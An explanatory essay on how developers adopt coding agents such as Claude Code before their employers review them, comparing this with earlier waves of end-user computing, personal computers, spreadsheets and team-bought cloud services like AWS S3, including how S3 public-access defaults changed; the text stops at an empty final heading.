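# How developers adopt AI agents before their organizations govern them

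## How software gets approved, and how an AI agent gets in first

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions towards a goal rather than only answer. Software developers use coding agents, which read and edit code, run commands and may submit finished changes. Coding agents went from research papers to daily use in about a year. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by February 2026 more than a fifth of 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had adopted one.

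Developers often start using an AI agent at work, and their employer finds out later. This is *bottom-up adoption*, in which individuals or teams start using a technology before the organization has decided to. *Organizational governance* is the procurement, security review, policies and technical settings by which an organization decides which technology its staff may use, and how. Governance is supposed to come before use, but with coding agents it often comes after, in large part because getting software approved takes longer than starting to use an agent.

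### A purchase, step by step

GitLab, which sells a platform for building software, publishes its procurement rules and target times in an open handbook. Suppose an engineer there wants a cloud service that costs $30,000 a year, comes from a supplier GitLab hasn't used before, and will hold sensitive data.

At that price, the engineer first needs bids from two vendors. The request then goes into the purchasing system, where a buyer checks the paperwork (2 days) and the vendor registers its bank and tax details. Finance has 2 days to confirm that the budget covers the cost, and the IT department has 2 days to read the vendor's completed questionnaire. Several reviews then run at the same time. Lawyers take one to three weeks or more to check a new vendor's terms, procurement staff take 12 days to negotiate the price, and the security and privacy teams take 4 to 14 days each. The engineer may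 start using the service only after a last check, which takes 2 days, and final approvals and signatures, which take another 4.

GitLab tells its staff to expect the process to take anywhere from 5 days to more than three weeks. The engineer's request is among the slower ones, because the upper targets add up to about a month if parallel reviews are counted once. That total excludes time GitLab does not control. The security team starts counting only after the supplier returns a questionnaire and supporting documents, which often takes a week or two, and negotiations with a new vendor can take several months. These are one company's targets, and actual times may be shorter or longer.

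The depth of the security review depends on the data the supplier will receive. Under GitLab's *Security Third Party Risk Management*, a supplier that will receive only low-risk data needs no assessment. One that will hold sensitive data in a cloud service must provide an independent audit of its security controls and evidence of a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into its systems. The service must also work with GitLab's single sign-on, the company login through which administrators create and close accounts. If the supplier falls short, the manager who wants the software can accept the risk on record or drop the request. Security cannot approve a supplier first and assess it afterwards, but there is an exception procedure for critical needs.

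Approval also expires. GitLab treats an assessment as valid for 12 months. A security incident, a new connection between systems or new functionality from an existing supplier can trigger another one sooner.

Cheap and free software goes through review as well. For a single employee's tool costing up to $5,000 a year, GitLab's *Individual Use Software* requires approval from the employee's manager, security and privacy, and says this may take several weeks. Products on a pre-approved list move faster. The company then issues a one-time virtual card for the purchase and does not reimburse employees who have already paid with their own card. Even a free trial with a vendor agreement needs legal and security approval before anyone signs, according to GitLab's *Non-Cost related Agreements*.

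### The same engineer at the command line

Now suppose the engineer installs Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, without asking anyone. Anthropic's *Terminal guide* explains the steps for complete beginners. The user opens a terminal, the window where one types commands, and pastes in one line that downloads and runs an installer. The user then types "claude", signs in through a browser, and can start giving the agent work. A developer usually has a terminal open already, so setup takes minutes.

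Several details keep the employer from noticing this. The installer puts the program in the user's home folder, where people can normally save files without an administrator's password. Anthropic accepts logins from individual subscriptions as well as company accounts, so the user doesn't need to submit a purchase request. The program then updates itself in the background.

Developers install command-line tools this way every week and like them in large part because they are easy to install, so the supplier isn't doing anything underhand. An employer can restrict installation, for instance by allowing only listed programs to run on company laptops. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* quotes David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that organizations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools".

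Technology used for work without the knowledge or approval of those responsible for the company's technology is called *shadow IT*, or usually *shadow AI* when it is an AI tool such as an agent. Official definitions differ on whether the technology has to be unknown or unapproved. NCSC's *Shadow IT* (2023) refers to "unknown assets", and *Managing unsanctioned IT*, from its New Zealand counterpart, NCSC-NZ, likewise covers whatever IT and security staff do not know about. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* instead counts any use of AI for work outside an official policy or approved approach. If a security team knows that forty developers are using an agent but has neither allowed nor forbidden it, there is no shadow AI under the New Zealand definition and there are forty cases under the Australian one.

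Bottom-up adoption is a broader category than shadow IT. If a developer installs an agent on Monday and the security team approves it by Tuesday, the adoption was still bottom-up, but the agent is no longer shadow IT.

The agencies agree that malice is rare. The NCSC attributes most shadow IT to people trying to get a task done with inadequate tools, and lists a slow or ineffective request process as a common cause. The month-long approval process is therefore part of the reason people take the five-minute route around it. The NCSC advises organizations not to blame staff, since punishment discourages their colleagues from speaking up, and to give people a fast, controlled way to get services outside the normal range.

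### What the agent does once it is running

An unapproved note-taking app mostly stores things. An agent acts, and how it acts determines where anyone could control it.

Two parts do the work. The model, which usually runs on the supplier's servers, takes in text and produces text. The *harness* is the program around the model that offers it tools, carries out its requests and decides when to ask the user. In Anthropic's product, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the description by Robbes and colleagues of coding agents in general matches it closely:

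1. The harness sends the model the user's task, a list of the tools available and everything that has happened in the conversation so far.
2. The model replies either with a message to the user, which ends the loop, or with a tool call: a structured piece of text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a command to run.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the harness may show the user a *permission prompt*, a request to approve the action. Depending on its settings it may also skip this step.
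4. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and returns to step 1.

Bolin's example is a user who asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The model doesn't have the file's contents, so it replies with a call to the shell tool, which runs terminal commands, to print the README. The harness runs the command, appends the file's text to the conversation and queries the model again. Bigger tasks repeat this cycle many more times. According to Bolin, a model could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user.

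The model doesn't act on the computer directly. The harness carries out its requests, including every file change, so step 3 is the natural place for a check, though that step is optional. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists several permission modes. In Manual mode, the harness asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. In Accept edits mode, it edits files and performs common file operations without asking, but asks about other commands. In Auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky, and the user sees few prompts. How well the prompts protect against harmful actions depends on how carefully the user reads them.

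### Why it can reach whatever the developer can

When someone starts a program, the operating system runs it under that person's account, with that person's permissions. The same is true of a harness started in a developer's terminal and of every command it launches. The computer treats a command the same way whether the developer typed it or the harness issued it.

A developer's machine also holds credentials, which are the passwords, keys and login tokens that prove the developer's identity to other systems. There is typically one for the company's code repository, one for its cloud provider, and perhaps one for a live customer database. Command-line tools use these automatically so that developers don't have to keep typing passwords. When the agent runs such a tool, the tool logs in as the developer, and the other system treats the request as the developer's. As Anthropic writes, "If you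 can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Nobody has to grant the agent separate access.

An engineer might ask an agent to find out why a test fails, which requires reading some code and running the test. But if the engineer's account can also delete a database or release a new version to customers, so can the agent's commands. The wording of the request limits what the model is likely to try, but it doesn't change the permissions.

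Harnesses do add limits of their own. Claude Code works freely within the project folder and needs the user's permission for files elsewhere. Codex can run commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can access. But Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and that tools users connect from other suppliers must enforce their own restrictions. Users can also give an agent more access through an *OAuth grant*, a click on "allow" that lets one service act on their account at another. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so the user can undo mistakes, but it has no such copy of a remote database.

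Attackers can also use inherited access. The NCSC warned in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that someone who exploits a vulnerable agent could gain the data, services and privileges that the agent legitimately held. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, named privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the new risks when it announced joint guidance on agents with five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. That guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), lists privilege first among the agent-specific risks.

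Ward (2026), in *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats*, argues that agents differ from earlier shadow IT because they can query databases and modify production records "all without human oversight". Agents do seem able to take these actions, but "without human oversight" is too strong as a general statement, because whether a human reviews an action beforehand depends on the permission mode somebody chose.

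### Four decisions of control

Who that somebody is turns out to be a better question than whether a company has "approved" an agent. Approval sounds like one decision, and in practice there are four:

- whether a tool enters the organization;
- what it can reach;
- which actions it takes without asking;
- what the product is, and whether it stays available.

In GitLab's purchasing process, reviewers decide whether the company can use a tool and ask what data the supplier will receive. The contract sets out what the supplier must deliver, and a change in the service can reopen the assessment.

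A developer can install an AI agent in five minutes without anyone else's approval, and the agent gets the developer's existing access to the repository and the database. Nobody has decided whether an agent should have that access. The person who granted it to the developer was thinking of an employee who works at human speed and reads what they type, and may have left the company years ago.

The supplier chooses which actions an agent takes by *default* without asking, and the developer can change this setting. An employer can overrule both through *managed settings*, which an administrator fixes for all users, but only if it knows about the tool. According to Anthropic, neither user nor project settings can override managed settings in Claude Code. The supplier can also change the product from one week to the next and decide which customers can use it.

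A company can also approve software without choosing its settings. It might negotiate an enterprise contract for months and then leave the defaults unchanged.

### Why review lags

Faster reviewers would help, but arithmetic limits how much. Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, says that for any queue in a steady state

items waiting = arrival rate × waiting time,

where all three are long-run averages. It does not matter how unevenly the items arrive or in which order anyone deals with them.

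At a hypothetical company, staff find 20 new AI tools a month and submit every one for review, which takes three months. On average, 20 × 3 = 60 tools are under review at any time. If staff wait for approval, the delay frustrates 60 groups of them. If they use the tools in the meantime, the company has 60 unreviewed tools in use, even though every employee has filled in the form and every reviewer is meeting the deadline. Cutting the review to three weeks, about 0.7 months, reduces the number to 14. The number of unreviewed tools in use reaches zero only if review is instant or everyone waits for approval.

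If the reviewers can clear only 15 tools a month, the queue is no longer stable and grows by 5 each month. Starting from 60, it reaches 120 after a year, and a tool submitted then waits 120 ÷ 15 = 8 months for its turn. Longer waits give people more reason not to submit tools at all.

The same law applies to tools that nobody submits, with time in use replacing review time. If developers secretly adopt five tools a month, and each is used for a year before its owner drops it or someone finds it, that adds another 60 to the total, which more review capacity would not reduce.

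IT Pro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* quotes the NCSC's forecast that, where policy does not meet the needs of the business, employees will go on adopting AI services before their employers "have had time to assess them". The agency expects the trend to strengthen as AI becomes cheaper and easier to get, which means a higher arrival rate in Little's law.

Approved tools also return to the queue when their assessments expire. If the invented company approves all 240 tools from its first year and, like GitLab, lets each assessment expire after 12 months, it has 20 renewals a month in its second year on top of 20 new tools. Reviewers who had just been keeping up now have to work twice as fast.

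A product can also change before its review expires, or even before the review is finished. One that changes weekly goes through about 13 versions during a three-month review. For example, Anthropic's documentation says that in earlier versions of Claude Code, terminal sessions started in Auto mode only on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. From version 2.1.283, Auto became the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions in general. A reviewer who tested an earlier version on an Enterprise plan would have approved a tool with a different starting mode, which a background update later changed. Auto mode may or may not be riskier than asking a busy developer to approve every command. But the change affects which actions the agent takes without asking, so a review that had settled that point would need to be redone, and the company might not notice the update.

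## Personal computers and spreadsheets brought in by staff

In the early 1980s, office staff wanted to avoid waiting for programmers. A large company's data-processing department ran the mainframe, its central computer, and wrote most of the software for it. A manager who wanted a new sales report had to ask the department and wait. Companies had too few analysts and programmers to meet demand, according to EDP Analyzer's *'Programming' by End Users* (1981), and some had begun to install software that let other employees write their own queries, reports and even whole applications. This was called *end-user computing*.

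### What employees built for themselves

Rockart and Flannery (1981), in *The Management of End User Computing*, interviewed about thirty people at a multibillion-dollar manufacturer of information-processing products, which they called "APEX". Employees there mostly programmed in APL, using terminals connected to the company's own computers. APEX had provided both the language and the terminals, so this was bottom-up use of an approved service, not shadow IT. But the company had not decided what people would build with it, and departmental budgets did not limit use as management had assumed they would. More than 3,000 employees were together spending over $10 million a year. Use was growing by almost 25% a year, while the total data-processing budget grew by 10%.

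Every interviewee gave the central department's slowness as a reason. One APL programmer said that a user would wait at least eight months for the central programmers to start, and that the work might then take years. Another reason was that the central department had a tight limit on staff, while a finance or marketing department could hire or train its own people, who appeared on the organization chart as "financial analysts" but spent their days programming.

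Rockart and Flannery estimated that 70% to 80% of users only ran programs that someone else had built, and about 10% wrote programs for their own needs. Another 5% to 10% belonged to informal groups that programmed for their colleagues, and official support staff made up less than 5%. The informal groups usually began with one analyst who had taught himself APL and got good results, and some grew until they were advertising their services inside the department. Their members did not think of themselves as programmers, and most felt that writing documentation was not their job.

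The programs ranged from quick "what if" models to routine inventory jobs, and some were very important. One employee had built and maintained a model that turned the company's budget into sales targets for each region. Regional analysts split those into branch targets, which fed the salesmen's bonus reporting system. The model lacked adequate documentation, and if any part of the processing failed, the salesmen would have no targets. APEX had standards for such programs, but they covered only systems "critical to the business". Users made that judgment about their own systems and rarely classed them as critical.

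Rockart and Flannery recommended that companies first find out what employees were doing and set policies with them, then help them find data and choose tools, and require documentation and audit procedures for critical applications. They wanted this done early because they had seen top managers cut projects indiscriminately, including worthwhile ones, when corporate computing outgrew its budgets in an earlier wave. The evidence is thirty interviews at one technology company, although they thought the findings fitted their other six sites.

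### Computers on the department's budget

Personal computers let departments do without the central machine. Many departments wanted one because of the spreadsheet, a grid whose cells hold text, numbers or formulas that refer to other cells. If the user changes one interest rate, the program recalculates everything that depends on it. According to *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (Levy, 1984), Dan Bricklin had the idea in a Harvard Business School classroom in the spring of 1978. The resulting program, VisiCalc, at first ran only on Apple computers, so a department that wanted the software bought the computer too.

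The market-research firm INPUT conducted 185 interviews across a range of industries for *Personal Computers in the I.S. Strategy* (1982). More than three-quarters of the departments that used personal computers had installed their first one within the past year, and more than three-quarters used VisiCalc or a similar program. A typical department had 35 employees and two to five machines, and a mid-range system cost $3,000 to $5,000. Users told INPUT that they solved problems in days or even hours, with no feasibility study or priority review. They were extremely satisfied, though INPUT noticed that people forgave defects in systems they had made themselves. Because the survey covered departments that already had personal computers, it does not show how many departments had adopted them.

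Sales also suggest a rush to adopt spreadsheets. VisiCalc's rival Lotus 1-2-3 came out in 1983, and *A Brief History of Spreadsheets* puts its maker's revenue at $53 million that year and $156 million the next.

Data-processing managers often didn't know where all the personal computers at their sites were. Data Decisions' *Micros At Big Firms* (February 1984) surveyed about a thousand managers, at sites averaging more than 1,900 employees. Only 25% thought they knew where all the personal computers were in use, a third could account for most of them, and 8% were not sure whether there were any. Other departments often paid for their own computers, which helps explain this. At sites where other departments had personal computers, 43% of managers said the department always paid from its own budget, and another 24% said it usually did. Nearly all the managers (93%) were at least somewhat in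 favor of personal computers for staff outside their department.

### Information centers, purchase lists and networks

Staff began using personal computers before most organizations had clear rules for them. *End-User Computing* (Chang, 1982), based on interviews in five European countries, found that most organizations encouraged employees to do their own computing, but few had clear policies on buying or using microcomputers. For *A Field Study of End User Computing*, interviewers in St. Louis spoke to 67 users and 19 computing professionals that winter and found departments trying to write policies in response to growth already under way.

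Many companies gave the job to an *information center*. IBM devised these in the mid-1970s, according to INPUT's *The Destiny of the Information Center* (1985). The first ones were rooms near the mainframe with a few terminals and printers, where a small staff helped employees find data and write their own reports. When personal computers arrived, management made the centers responsible for those too. INPUT titled its account of management's attitude "'Garbage Can' for End-User Computing Initiatives". Staff hired to help users now also had to choose hardware and software, set compatibility standards and run training.

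How much the central department could control was an open question. In its 1982 report, INPUT described five possible roles, from controller down to informal adviser, and considered the first "usually not feasible". It recommended a coordinator and laid out a procedure:

1. The department decides to buy a computer or a program.
2. It may check the item against an approved list, though this step is optional.
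3. It fills in a notification form for the purchasing department and the coordinator.
4. If the item cost more than $200, it later reports on the results.

The purchasing department could receive its form after the purchase, so the company would learn what its staff had bought but might not have had a say in it. Even this was ambitious for 1982, when INPUT thought few companies, if any, had adopted most of its recommendations.

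Lists of recommended personal computers caught on quickly, and by 1984, 73% of the managers that Data Decisions surveyed provided one. But only 18% of managers at sites where other departments had personal computers dictated which system to buy. Nearly half made the decision together with the department, and only 20% thought that dictating the choice would be ideal.

Organizations had good reasons not to control personal computers too tightly. Pyburn (1986), in *Managing Personal Computer Use*, studied eight firms and warned that tight control could drive users "underground", where standards have little effect, although a hands-off policy often led to poor applications. *Successful Implementation of End-User Computing*, a study of ten large firms, found that firms often tightened control when top management worried about cost, and that this could make users less satisfied.

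Networks made it more practical to manage personal computers centrally. In 1984, by INPUT's count, 90% of business microcomputers were standalone, so inspecting one meant walking over to it. The firm forecast that 70% would share resources by 1990. On a network, administrators can require a login to open shared files, and they can install software and fix settings on many machines from one place. A conference slide titled *End-User Empowerment* dates the change from "user-owned" to "IS-owned" architecture to 1996. One slide is thin evidence for a date, and companies surely differed, but the shift toward central control is familiar from office laptops that ask for an administrator's password.

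### What the organization got back

Organizations largely regained control over which tools were brought in. They took over purchasing and then the machines themselves, years after departments had first chosen their own.

The data-processing department had never entirely lost control over what the tools could reach. A personal computer bought in 1982 came with no access to the company's records, and only about a fifth of those in INPUT's survey could connect to another computer. The department could therefore decide whether to let users into the main files or give them extracts, a choice Chang listed among the key issues. Two years later, 44% of managers in the Data Decisions survey offered users access to central data, and 74% expected to within a year. Coding agents differ greatly, because they start with whatever access the developer has. People without access to the central files could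 still type in figures from a printed report. Even at APEX, where everyone was on the company's own system, many users re-entered data because some files were hard to get at.

The supplier decided whether a program stayed on sale. In 1985 Lotus bought the company behind VisiCalc and discontinued the program, which a spokesperson called "no longer necessary". Copies that customers already owned would still run, so no department immediately lost its spreadsheets.

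Employees still decided what the software did once it was on their desks. An administrator can choose the spreadsheet program, its version and who may open a file without knowing what the file's formulas calculate. Anyone who can type a formula can write a program, and nobody needs to approve it before a budget depends on it. Panko and Port (2013), in *End User Computing*, compare this work to dark matter because there is an enormous amount of it and computing departments, researchers and management have mostly not seen it. They list errors, privacy violations and leaks of trade secrets among its risks, but also credit it with critical gains in decision making.

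Errors are hard to avoid because spreadsheets contain so many formulas. Suppose a careful author gets one formula in a hundred wrong, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that a spreadsheet with n formulas has at least one error is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% for 100 formulas and over 99% for 500. The one-in-a-hundred rate is only an illustration, and real mistakes are not independent. People copy formulas down a column, so a single slip can appear in fifty cells while another spreadsheet has none. Many errors also do no harm. But the sum shows why an author's confidence in each formula is a poor guide to the whole file. A colleague who receives only the printed total has even less to go on. One manager in the Data Decisions survey expected "mass managerial confusion" because nobody would know where the numbers came from.

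### What research on shadow IT found

Researchers later studied such systems under the name shadow IT. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed the literature and separated shadow IT from *business-managed IT*, which a business department buys or runs openly, either with the computing department's agreement or by sharing responsibility with it. Some ways of governing business-managed IT cannot work on systems that the computing department doesn't know about. The APEX programs were mostly business-managed, though not well run, while a personal computer that the data-processing manager didn't know about was closer to shadow IT.

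Research on the causes of shadow IT agrees with what the APEX interviewees said. Raković, Sakal and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow IT – Systematic Literature Review*, describe shadow IT as mostly the work of experts in fields other than computing who need to handle non-routine problems for which the official system has no suitable function. Researchers often cite Behrens's 2009 case study of a shadow system for the point that such systems can make up for the shortcomings of central ones. In Steven Alter's more general theory of workarounds, people change part of an established way of working, or go around it, when it seems to keep them from their goals. The result may help them while causing trouble for someone else. A later review of 67 studies, *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, found that the main motive had shifted from convenience to keeping the business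 running, and then to improving how it worked.

Managers disagree about whether to treat computers and spreadsheets brought in by staff as a security failure or as a sign of unmet needs. The security concern has a real basis, because nobody can audit a system they don't know exists. In the 1984 survey, 40% of managers expected problems with data security and control of sensitive information, but that figure doesn't measure actual incidents. The sales-target model at APEX is better evidence of risk because the company had come to depend on it, though it shows fragility rather than a breach.

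The evidence that shadow systems arise from unmet needs comes mainly from interviews in which users explain why they acted, and people tend to describe their own rule-breaking in a favorable light. How organizations treat these systems after discovering them is stronger evidence. *Leaving the Shadow* used 35 interviews to profile 27 shadow systems and found four outcomes: the organization phased the system out, replaced it, moved it to the computing department, or left it with the business department that ran it. It would be odd for organizations to keep any of these systems if they were only a security failure. Still, a company may keep a bad system because replacing it costs too much, and 27 profiles can't show how common each outcome is.

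The two views are partly compatible, since the same APEX model met a need and created a risk. Neither side has a good estimate of the net effect. Case studies cover systems that somebody built and somebody else later found, so they leave out systems that were abandoned unnoticed and those still hidden. *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT* reviewed 107 works and found that 51% did not draw on any established theory. A fair test would compare departments that used an unapproved tool with similar departments that wanted one but could not get it, and would count errors and leaks as well as hours saved.

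## Cloud services bought by individual teams

From 2006, a developer could rent a server over the internet and pay for it by the hour. Unlike a personal computer that a department bought for itself, a rented server was not on a desk where a manager could find it. Renting computing power and storage in this way is called *cloud computing*, and its first big supplier was Amazon Web Services (AWS), an arm of the online retailer Amazon.

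### Servers on a payment card

A team that wanted its own server usually had to ask the organization for capital funding, which is money for equipment that will last for years. Finance checked the request against the year's budget, and the computing department had to find space for the machine and set it up. Either department could refuse the project or delay it until the following year.

AWS's prices were too low for that process. Its storage service, S3, opened in March 2006 at $0.15 per gigabyte a month with no minimum fee, according to Amazon's *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage*. In August, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta* offered virtual servers at 10 cents an hour, which came to $876 for a full year or 80 cents for an eight-hour day. The beta had a waiting list at first. Barr's *Additional EC2 Beta Spots Now Open* said that AWS had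 cleared the list by admitting everyone on it who had access to S3 and a valid payment method.

Developers could sign up for S3 through a few web pages. AWS's *Paying For Web Services* lists the steps as opening a free account, accepting the license agreement, and confirming a credit card and billing address. Developers did not have to call AWS, hold a meeting, negotiate a contract or pay anything up front, any of which might have alerted their employer to the purchase. With a card, the employer found out from the monthly statement, and by then refusing the purchase meant switching off something people already used.

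Parts of NASA bought cloud services this way. They could use a purchase card for services that cost less than $3,000, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Progress in Adopting Cloud-Computing Technologies* (2013). At the launch price, $3,000 would rent one server for more than three years. The same office's *Security of NASA's Cloud Computing Services* (2017) cites a procurement official who explained that a card purchase leaves no contract in which to put the recommended security clauses.

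### Counting what the IT department had missed

The best-known counts of unapproved cloud services come from Cisco, a network equipment maker. In 2015 Cisco reported that IT departments at its large customers thought their companies used 51 cloud services on average, when the actual number was 730. Half a year later, Cisco reported that the departments' estimate was 91 and the actual number was 1,220.

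Cisco ran software that tracked activity on the networking and security devices it had sold to these companies, according to CIO Dive. Unlike a survey, the software recorded what employees' computers did rather than what people remembered or admitted. But traffic to a service doesn't show that anyone kept company data there or hid their use of it. The 1,220 services included an average of 71 financial services, such as banking and tax applications, and Channel Insider's *Businesses Underestimate Shadow IT, Cisco Warns* gives ADP's payroll service as an example of what IT departments were estimating. A finance department that pays staff through an outside service has usually bought it openly.

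Cisco's *You Can't Manage What You Can't See* (2016), the release that announced the 1,220 figure, also launched a product for finding and monitoring cloud services at about $1 to $2 per employee per month, so Cisco had a commercial interest in the finding. The companies in the count had already engaged Cisco to look at their cloud use, so they may not be typical. The release says IT departments underestimated the number of services by "up to 25 times", though Cisco's average count was 13 times the departments' average estimate. That ratio had been 14 in mid-2015, when Cisco predicted it would reach 20 by the end of the year. The number of services rose sharply, but the IT departments' estimates rose slightly faster.

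Forrester analyst Andras Cser told reporters that his own estimates of shadow IT were closer to 30% to 40%. If he meant the share of services that IT doesn't know about, Cisco's comparable figure would be 93%.

NASA's auditors, who had no product to sell, found a much smaller gap. In 2013 the chief information officer's office did not know about two of the eight companies that supplied the agency with cloud services. Only 3 of the 15 NASA organizations surveyed thought they had to coordinate with the office before moving data to a public cloud. By the 2017 audit the office had a registry of 30 services, including 22 it had approved and 8 it had discovered while testing a monitoring tool at two NASA centers. The auditors found 20 unregistered services, mostly through questionnaires, of which they sent 60 and got 22 back.

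So the registry listed 30 of at least 50 services. The real total was probably higher, because many people didn't reply and a questionnaire relies on staff to admit what they use. But local officials at the centers had approved 14 of the 20 missing services, even though headquarters didn't know about them. Cisco's traffic counts can't distinguish services like these from unapproved ones.

Even a popular, easy-to-use service could cause harm. Some NASA staff kept agency documents on the file-sharing service Dropbox without authorization. In 2012, hackers stole the email addresses and passwords of 68 million Dropbox users. When the stolen data seemed to be for sale in 2016, NASA asked its staff what they had stored there. The files included personal information and data under arms-export controls.

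### How a storage bucket becomes public

S3 stores files in *buckets*, named containers that each have a web address. New buckets have always been private, but for years a developer could make one publicly readable in a single step, using either an access control list or a bucket policy. An access control list is attached to a bucket or a single file and names the accounts or groups that may read or write it. A bucket policy sets rules for the whole bucket and can admit anonymous visitors.

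Some storage buckets should be public, such as those that hold a website's pictures, but the same setting can expose a customer database. In 2017 UpGuard, a security company that sells tools for detecting leaks, found several serious examples.

The largest exposed bucket belonged to Deep Root Analytics, a contractor to the Republican Party. According to UpGuard's *The RNC Files* (2017), anyone who entered the six-character Amazon subdomain "dra-dw" could download personal details of 198 million American voters. The bucket held 1.1 terabytes of open files and another 24 terabytes that the public could not read, so someone there evidently knew how to restrict files but had not restricted all of them.

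The publisher Dow Jones exposed customer data partly because an AWS setting had a misleading name. The company's bucket was open to "Authenticated Users", which sounds like logged-in staff but meant anyone with an AWS account, and an account is free. UpGuard's *Cloud Leak* (2017) puts the number of customers exposed at close to 4 million, while Dow Jones confirmed 2.2 million. In July, UpGuard reported a similar leak at the telephone company Verizon, in a post also titled *Cloud Leak*. UpGuard estimated that it exposed up to 14 million customers, and Verizon said 6 million. An engineer at one of Verizon's suppliers ran that bucket, so Verizon's IT department could have missed it even with a complete list of the company's own cloud accounts.

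ITPro's *AWS S3 problems* argued after an earlier scan that users were to blame for open buckets. Strictly speaking they were, since Amazon's buckets were closed by default. But a publisher, a telecoms supplier and a political contractor all made the same kind of mistake within weeks, so it seems fair to look at the design too.

### A warning, then an option, then a default

AWS began by emailing customers whose S3 buckets any internet user could read, asking them in July 2017 to check that this was intentional, according to iTnews' *AWS warns users about open S3 buckets*. That November, it marked public buckets in its web console and added tools for checking permissions. TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* reported that "none of this seemed to work."

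On November 15, 2018, AWS introduced Block Public Access, an optional set of four switches that override the other permissions (AWS, 2018). Two switches apply to access control lists and two to bucket policies. In each pair, one switch rejects new grants of public access and the other cancels the effect of existing grants. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*, an administrator can turn the switches on for a whole account, and nobody can then undo this from an individual bucket.

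From then on, all four switches were on by default for buckets that people created in the web console, but not for buckets they created from the command line, a script or a template. Developers tend to work in those last three ways, so for more than four years many of them did not get the safer default.

AWS closed that gap in 2023. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), posted on December 13, said the lock would apply to all new buckets, however customers created them. The rollout started on April 5, 2023, and by April 28 AWS (2023) had extended it to every region. A developer who wants a public bucket now has to remove the lock, which takes a separate permission, before granting public access. Anyone who skips the first step gets an "access denied" error, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*. AWS also switched off access control lists on new buckets, and with them the "Authenticated Users" group. The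 changes did not affect existing buckets.

### Exposed buckets before and after

The option to lock buckets doesn't seem to have been enough on its own. *Stratosphere* (2023), which searched for vulnerable buckets and ran decoys from October 2020 to January 2021, found that AWS buckets created or updated within the past year were on average four times as likely to be vulnerable as those from ten years earlier. Google's cloud showed no such pattern. The older buckets may look safer because owners had fixed or deleted the worst ones. Still, two years after AWS offered the lock, new buckets were not obviously getting safer. The researchers also found 7,475 messages that strangers had left in 4,769 public buckets, many warning the owners that anyone could write to the buckets.

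The share of storage buckets left public appears to have fallen sharply since 2013. That year the security firm Rapid7 checked 12,328 buckets and found that 1,951 of them, or 16%, were public, according to eWEEK's *Amazon S3 Users Exposing Data to Public Due to Bad 'Bucket' Settings*. Tripwire reported that a later scan of 100,000 buckets by another firm, HTTPCS, found that 10% were public. By 2024 the figure was 1.48%, according to data from the monitoring company Datadog cited in This Week Health's *Cloud Security Study Reveals Ongoing Risks Despite Improved Protections*.

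These figures shouldn't be read as a single trend, though. Rapid7 and HTTPCS searched for buckets from the outside, while Datadog looks inside the accounts of its own customers, who care enough about their systems to pay for monitoring. Datadog's data also include buckets whose names no outsider would guess. All three figures include buckets that are public on purpose.

Comparisons within Datadog's data are safer. Datadog told investors that the share of S3 buckets covered by a public access block rose from 73% to 79% in the year to 2024. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* credits the rise to wider awareness and to the 2023 default, which blocks public access to new buckets. The default alone could explain it. If the number of buckets grew by 29% and customers left the settings on old and new buckets unchanged, the share without a block would fall from 27% to 27 ÷ 1.29 = 21%.

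Microsoft's cloud provides a more direct test than a count of blocks on public access, because Datadog compared actual exposure there from one year to the next. Microsoft began blocking public access on new storage accounts in November 2023, and the share of its storage containers open to the public fell from 5% to 2.6% within a year. The data cover only one year and one company's customers, and awareness was presumably rising too. But awareness alone can't easily explain a drop of nearly half, since years of headlines had much less effect.

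### Tools for the organization

Meanwhile, AWS Organizations had given companies a way to gather their many accounts into one structure and set limits that hold in all of them. An administrator can turn on the public access lock for chosen accounts and prevent the account owners from changing it. More recently, AWS has let administrators apply the lock across a whole organization with a single policy. Datadog's 2025 data, reported by KBI.Media, show 86% of companies with several accounts inside an AWS Organization and 70% with all of their accounts in one.

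Companies can also extend single sign-on to the cloud, so that closing one account shuts a departing employee out. But this doesn't cover the access keys that programs often use to log in, and those keep working until someone deletes them. In the 2026 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, 30% of AWS users had a key more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023.

Cloud access security brokers can find services outside the company's own accounts. They monitor the traffic between staff and cloud services, list what people use, and can block what the company hasn't approved. A tool of this kind found eight services at NASA. The agency approved the purchase of a broker in September 2016, though its auditors weren't sure it would ever turn on the blocking. The chief information officer told the auditors that she was not overly worried about small unapproved uses and expected people to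 gradually move to approved services once NASA's cloud culture was more mature.

These tools support the view that control returned to the customer, but only for accounts the company knows about. A company can now enforce a ban on public buckets, and its policy is stronger than AWS's default, which a developer with the right permission can switch off. If a developer opens an account on a personal card, however, no organization-wide policy applies to it, it isn't connected to the company login, and a broker may detect only its traffic. Of these protections, only AWS's default covers that account. AWS chose both the default and when to introduce it, and nothing in the 2023 announcement suggests that AWS couldn't have made the change in 2018.

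Organizations that sought control over their teams' cloud services regained it, and for the rest, AWS blocked public access to storage buckets by default. The default probably protected more people from accidentally public buckets than the organizations' own efforts did. But it does not affect what data a team puts in the cloud or which of the company's own programs can read it.

### An approved cloud that failed

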